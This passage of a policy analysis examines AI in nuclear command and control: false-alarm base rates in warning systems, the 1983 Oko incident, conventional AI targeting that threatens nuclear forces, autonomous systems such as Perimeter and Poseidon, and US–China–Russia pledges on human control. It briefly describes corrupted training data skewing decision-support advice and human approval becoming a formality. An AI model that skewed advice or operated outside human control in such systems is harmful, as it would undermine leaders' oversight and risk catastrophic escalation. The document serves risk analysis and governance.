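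Rare outcomes would be hard to study even then. Suppose staffs recommend a nuclear threat in 10 percent of exercises without a model and in 15 percent with one. Researchers would need nearly 700 exercises in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Comparing the options that staffs consider would be more practical, since every exercise produces a list of them. Asking experts to respond to the benchmark's existing scenarios would be cheaper still, and would show whether the models threaten nuclear use more readily than the people they advise.

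## Which lessons carry over to nuclear-armed states

Ukraine's developers can study video of more than 2,000 strikes a day, while no state has had to detect a nuclear missile attack. Success with drones is therefore poor evidence that AI would be reliable in nuclear warning. Other lessons from these wars carry over better, including that human approval can quickly become a formality and that cheap weapons can reach important targets.

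### What nuclear command and control does

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and orders their use. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares how states define it. The US definition covers five functions, while Chinese usage is narrower, referring mainly to software for technical systems. In every nuclear-armed state, the system has to give leaders timely warning and let them carry out their plans.

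| Function | What people do | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Officers watch satellites and radars and judge whether an attack is under way | Detect launches in sensor data and filter out harmless signals |
| Planning | Staffs prepare possible strikes | Suggest targets and update plans when enemy launchers move |
| Decision making | A leader consults advisers and decides | Summarise intelligence, predict the enemy's next step, recommend a response |
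| Force direction | Staffs send orders, and crews check that they are genuine | Route messages around damaged links |
| Force management | Crews maintain, guard and move the weapons | Predict faults and schedule repairs |

Most discussion of AI concerns warning, targeting and decision support. The consequences of an error differ greatly between functions. A scheduling error might keep a submarine in port for an extra week, while a warning error could convince a president that missiles are incoming.

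A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Officers need part of that time to detect the launch, check it and reach the president, who might then have only about ten minutes to decide before the first impact. Both countries keep some forces ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack. In a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer write that other states have more time. France has no policy of launching on warning, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A false alarm is less dangerous in a country that needs hours to launch.

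The number of people who must agree to a nuclear strike matters too. In France, Russia and the United States one leader can order a strike, while China may require a collective decision. A second person can catch a mistake only if they have other information, so a committee whose members all read the same AI-written summary may be no better protected against mistakes than a president alone.

### Errors in warning and advice

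In September 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system, Oko, reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no better sensor than Oko, but he considered whether such an attack made sense and judged that the alarm was false. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, when he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds. The satellites had mistaken sunlight for rocket exhaust.

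People often tell this story as an argument for human control. The false alarm came from Oko, a much simpler system than modern AI, so keeping AI out of warning systems would not remove the danger of faulty automation. We also cannot infer from one good decision how often officers would make the same choice.

AI could do well at detecting missile launches and predicting where the missiles will land. Satellites regularly observe missile tests, space launches and conventional missile attacks, so engineers have real data on what a launch looks like, and physical laws determine where a missile will land. SIPRI contrasts this with predicting intentions, where AI is weaker because it has to infer what people are thinking from what they do. Mobile launchers might leave their garages to prepare for an attack, hide from one or take part in an exercise, and the images could look the same in all three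 cases.

Su and colleagues report widespread concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train AI on. They write that the lack of data on the consequences of a nuclear launch "compels reliance on large language models". That seems too strong, because engineers can also use physical models and simulated attacks. But simulations include only the attacks their designers imagined, and an enemy planning a first strike would try something else.

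Decision-support software can mislead even when every fact it displays is correct. SIPRI divides such software into descriptive systems, which organise information; predictive systems, which estimate what will happen; and prescriptive systems, which recommend what to do. A descriptive system could influence a leader by putting an enemy's troop movements at the top of the screen and a conciliatory message on the third page, which a leader with ten minutes might never reach.

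An enemy could also interfere with the advice an AI system gives. Su and colleagues warn that corrupted training data could skew a system's outputs, and that users might not notice because they cannot see how the system produces them. An attacker who could influence the advice would not need to hack a launch system, which states guard very closely.

### Why most alarms can be false

A warning system can be very accurate and still give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system evaluates one million events, of which 100 are real attacks. If it detects 99 percent of the attacks and raises an alarm for 0.1 percent of the harmless events, it will give 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

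Suppose a system screened one million events, 100 of which were attacks. If it detected 99 of the attacks and raised about 1,000 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless events, only about 9 percent of its roughly 1,099 alarms would be real.

If *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

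| Assumption | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| The original example | 9% |
| The system detects every attack | 9% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 50% |
| One event in a million is an attack | 0.1% |
| One event in 100 is an attack | 91% |
| Two independent systems must both raise the alarm | 99% |
| As above, but a tenth of the first system's false alarms always fool the second | 49% |

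Better detection barely helps, because most of the problem comes from harmless events. Adding a second system helps greatly if it makes different mistakes from the first. Early-warning centres therefore compare data from satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with data from radars, which detect the objects in flight. Two AI programs trained on the same simulated attacks would be a much weaker check, even if each performed well in tests.

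The example is hypothetical, and its rate of attacks is far too high for peacetime. Officers who know that every previous alarm was false have good reason to wait for confirmation. The danger grows in a crisis, when they have reason to think an attack is more likely. If they raise their estimate of the share of events that are attacks from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the probability that an alarm from the same system is real rises from 9 to 91 percent.

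An error in one program could therefore make an error in another much more dangerous. For example, predictive software might wrongly classify an exercise as preparation for war, leading a leader to believe that an attack is coming. If the warning system raised one of its ordinary false alarms an hour later, the leader would have two apparently separate reasons to believe in an attack that isn't happening. This could happen even if a person made every decision. False alarms might also become more frequent in a crisis, with more aircraft in the air and more jamming.

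Nobody could check the system's 99 percent detection rate against experience, either, because engineers have no nuclear attacks to test it on. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system detects at least 99 percent of nuclear attacks, they would need about 300 attacks without a miss. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, because harmless events happen every day.

### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

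AI could also make nuclear war more likely without being connected to a nuclear weapon. SIPRI's paper concentrates on this indirect risk, which it describes as relatively underexplored. Software for conventional warfare can shorten the time leaders have to decide, and conventional weapons can threaten the forces a state relies on to retaliate.

Nuclear and conventional forces are hard to separate. The United States uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and conventional missile attacks. Russia's Iskander and China's DF-26 missile systems can both use either kind of warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American software might search for DF-26 launchers because they threaten US ships and bases. It could correctly recognise every launcher and still be unable to distinguish the nuclear-armed ones. If American commanders attacked the launchers to destroy conventional missiles, China's leaders might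 think the United States had begun trying to destroy their nuclear arsenal.

This would be inadvertent escalation, and a human in the loop would not necessarily prevent it. An officer who approved each strike might be no better able than the software to identify what was inside the launcher. The software would contribute to the escalation by finding launchers faster, so more of them could be destroyed before the two governments had time to talk.

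An attack on enough nuclear forces could leave a state unable to retaliate. Leaders who feared this might use their weapons before losing them. SIPRI thinks that large and varied arsenals will remain relatively secure in the near term, because an attacker would have to destroy submarines, missile silos and several airbases. Smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. SIPRI also thinks China is probably expanding its nuclear arsenal partly because it worries about American conventional weapons.

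A success rate that would be excellent for a drone unit would be disastrous in a strike on mobile nuclear launchers, because each launcher that survives might destroy a city. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 35 percent for ten launchers and 0.5 percent for 50. At 99 percent per launcher, those chances rise to 90 and 61 percent.

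An attacker who did this calculation would probably be deterred. But the defender has to guess how good the attacker's tracking is, and may prepare for the worst by spreading launchers out, keeping them on higher alert or giving local commanders more authority. These steps all make an accident more likely, even if the attacker's software doesn't work very well.

Ukraine's strikes on Russian bombers and warning radars are the best real-world evidence on this route. SIPRI calls the drones used in these attacks "AI-enabled", but AI's role is poorly documented. The strikes provide more evidence about the vulnerability of aircraft parked in the open than about AI, and none about submarines at sea.

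### Which battlefield lessons survive the comparison

AI's success in combat is a poor argument for using similar technology in nuclear systems, because a drone crew can try again. If a guided drone misses a truck, the crew loses a few thousand dollars at most and sends another. In nuclear warning, repetition increases the risk. Suppose software and its operators evaluate 1,000 events a day and wrongly confirm an attack in one event per million. They would make that mistake about once every 1,000 days, or less than three years.

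Drone software also improves because developers can retrain it on video of its misses. A nuclear warning system gets this kind of feedback only about false alarms, so a serious weakness in recognising a real attack might go undiscovered for 30 years. The rapid updates that are useful to Ukraine would be a hazard in a system where each new version needs thorough testing before anyone can rely on it.

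The case for autonomy when a radio link fails applies only partly to nuclear weapons. A drone that loses its pilot can finish its attack, and the worst result is usually a wasted drone or a strike on the wrong target. Most people would want a nuclear weapon that loses contact with its leaders to do nothing. But a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has the opposite incentive. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could reportedly pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. According to SIPRI, Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Radio waves travel poorly through seawater, so Poseidon, like a jammed FPV drone, can't rely on a radio link to its operators.

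The war in Gaza shows that an organisation can require human approval while leaving little time for judgment, and this lesson carries over more readily to nuclear-armed states. Israeli officers hurried because they had a great many targets and their commanders wanted more. A leader facing a nuclear alarm would have only one decision to make, with the best-informed advisers in the country, but would be hurried by the missiles' short flight time. An army can give its officers more time by approving fewer targets a day. A nuclear-armed state can't change the flight time of incoming missiles, but it could give its leaders longer to decide by not planning to launch before impact.

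It is also unclear how far experiments on people's use of machine advice apply to leaders of nuclear-armed states. Participants deferred to the advice in some experiments and were averse to it in others, and none of the experiments involved a head of state. Keeping a person in charge protects against some software errors, but it does not guarantee a good decision.

### Three positions on AI's nuclear role

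One argument for keeping AI out of both nuclear decisions and nuclear warning is that a modest gain in speed does not justify even a small chance of an unnecessary nuclear war. No one can test warning software against a real nuclear attack, and its reasoning may be too opaque for an officer to challenge within minutes. Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, has argued that such opacity in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and create doubt in an emergency. Excluding AI completely would also be easier to maintain than limiting its influence. Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, says in ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) that AI is entering so many areas, including early warning, that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

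Excluding AI is difficult because it requires deciding what counts as AI. Warning systems have processed sensor data automatically for decades, and an older program may make mistakes that a newer one would catch. If officers have more data than they can read, without software to sort it they could miss the one image that shows an alarm is false.

Supporters of a limited role for AI can therefore argue that it would help people avoid nuclear war. Su and colleagues note that faster processing could help detect an attack sooner, giving leaders more time. If analysis that now takes six minutes took two, a president with ten minutes to decide would have fourteen. AI could also check an existing system's alarms. If a separate program in the earlier example dismissed 90 percent of the false alarms and 1 percent of the real ones, the share of remaining alarms that were real would rise from 9 to about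 50 percent.

This benefit depends on the program making different mistakes from the system it checks, and on leaders using the extra minutes to think. Commanders might instead expect quicker answers, or shorten the procedure because the software saves time. A program that dismisses alarms could also worry leaders who fear missing a real attack. A safer design would let the program flag an alarm as doubtful or request another check, but never cancel an alarm by itself. The program would still need years of testing alongside the existing system before anyone acted on its output.

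SIPRI's work supports a third position, that AI in conventional forces deserves more attention than AI inside nuclear systems. Armed forces already use AI to find targets and steer drones, and they update it quickly. Nuclear commanders have strong reasons to be cautious, but a conventional commander looking for missile launchers may not realise that the other side regards them as part of its nuclear deterrent. Promising that people will decide on nuclear use does not slow the conventional fighting that could lead to that decision.

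The weakness of this argument is the lack of evidence about how much AI adds to the threat to nuclear forces. Long-range missiles, satellites and cyberattacks could threaten those forces without it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports clear limits on military AI but told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

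These positions are partly compatible, since someone can oppose AI in nuclear warning and also think that AI in conventional warfare is the larger risk. The disagreement is over whether software should help with warning, and current evidence justifies at most a supporting role. Software could help, but the support for this comes from calculations and designs, and more computing power can't make up for the lack of data on nuclear attacks. AI in conventional warfare is the more urgent subject because armies are already using it near forces that matter to nuclear deterrence.

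### What nuclear-armed states have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published similar statements, according to Diyalog Gazetesi's *Tarihi adım*. The one-sentence commitment took more than a year to negotiate, according to Ta Nea's *Η απειλή των πυρηνικών όπλων στα χρόνια της ΑΙ* (2025). It covers only the decision, so a state could use AI to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response without breaking the commitment. Many summaries suggest something broader. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), for example, describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

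The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment to human control in 2022, covering actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). SIPRI counted five of the nine nuclear-armed states as having explicitly promised human control by June 2025. Including less direct statements brings the count to seven.

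Most of these states have resisted a wider rule. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* claims that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution and that these states objected to its vague language.

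The reason may be the resolution's scope, since it demanded human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, including the parts that use AI. A government could sincerely want a president to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and still refuse to let other states tell it how to process radar data. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, so the vote is better evidence of which rules nuclear-armed states will accept than of how they will act.

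A broader UN resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5 in the same session. Russia and North Korea voted against it, as they had against a similar text in committee in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States did not vote against the 2024 text but voted against the 2025 resolution.

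The US government has since shown more interest in talking to China. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", along with a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify, or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly.

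US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China had established the AI dialogue and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 20 November he said that Trump and Xi had also agreed, at a meeting in Shenzhen, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

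This goes beyond the 2024 statement because it includes conventional war, where SIPRI sees a neglected danger. But VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. "Major" has no public definition, and being "involved" could mean only signing an order. A drone boat that fired on a ship by itself might not count as a major operation, even though it could lead to one.

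Russia has stayed further from such commitments. Before the Shenzhen meetings, Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA* relayed a South China Morning Post report that the United States, China and Russia were discussing a joint promise to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. It described Russia as more cautious than China about formal limits. On 19 November the three leaders declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration's full text, published in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»*, does not mention AI.

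### What human control would have to mean

Su and colleagues find broad agreement that people should keep control, but no shared definition of which actions this covers. Some governments may mean that a person must approve a launch, and others that a person can stop one.

A president can have control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in the sense of the 2024 statement, and still have little chance of catching an error. This would be true of a president who receives an alarm and sees only one AI-generated assessment and one recommended strike, with four minutes to respond. A president would have a better chance after speaking to officers at a radar station and a satellite centre and hearing that they disagree, with time to wait because enough of the country's submarines would survive an attack.

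A useful definition of human control would therefore have to cover the information behind a decision. It could require at least two sources that do not depend on the same software, a clear label on every AI-generated assessment, and staff with the authority to report doubts. It would also have to specify whether delegation to a surviving crew, as in Perimeter, counts. The crew might make the final decision, but sensors would help determine when it had the authority to do so.

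Other states would find most of this hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what a computer does with radar data. Inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret facilities, and the state could install different software after they left. Their findings might also help an enemy plan a cyberattack.

Physical arrangements are somewhat easier to demonstrate. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to separate launch systems from networks that run AI, using hardware that lets data flow in only one direction and locks that need two people. A state could show another government a model of such a device without revealing its codes. This would help establish that software could not launch a missile by itself, but it would not show whether software had written the advice that persuaded a president to launch.

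Leaders may keep a promise not to let a machine start a nuclear war even when no one can check, because they have their own reasons to prevent it. They have less reason to limit AI in warning systems or conventional targeting if they believe an enemy is gaining an advantage from it. SIPRI suggests hotlines, advance notifications and training in how to challenge AI-generated recommendations, all of which would be useful even if the other side cheated.

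States could also reduce the harm from a false alarm without agreeing on a definition of AI. Since 1998 India has proposed a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. If crews needed hours to prepare a missile, leaders would have time to discover that a warning was wrong, whether the error came from a person, an old computer or a new model. Verification would still be imperfect, and a state might fear that its rival could return to high alert first. But inspectors could check whether a warhead was on a missile much more easily than whether a president had relied too heavily on software.
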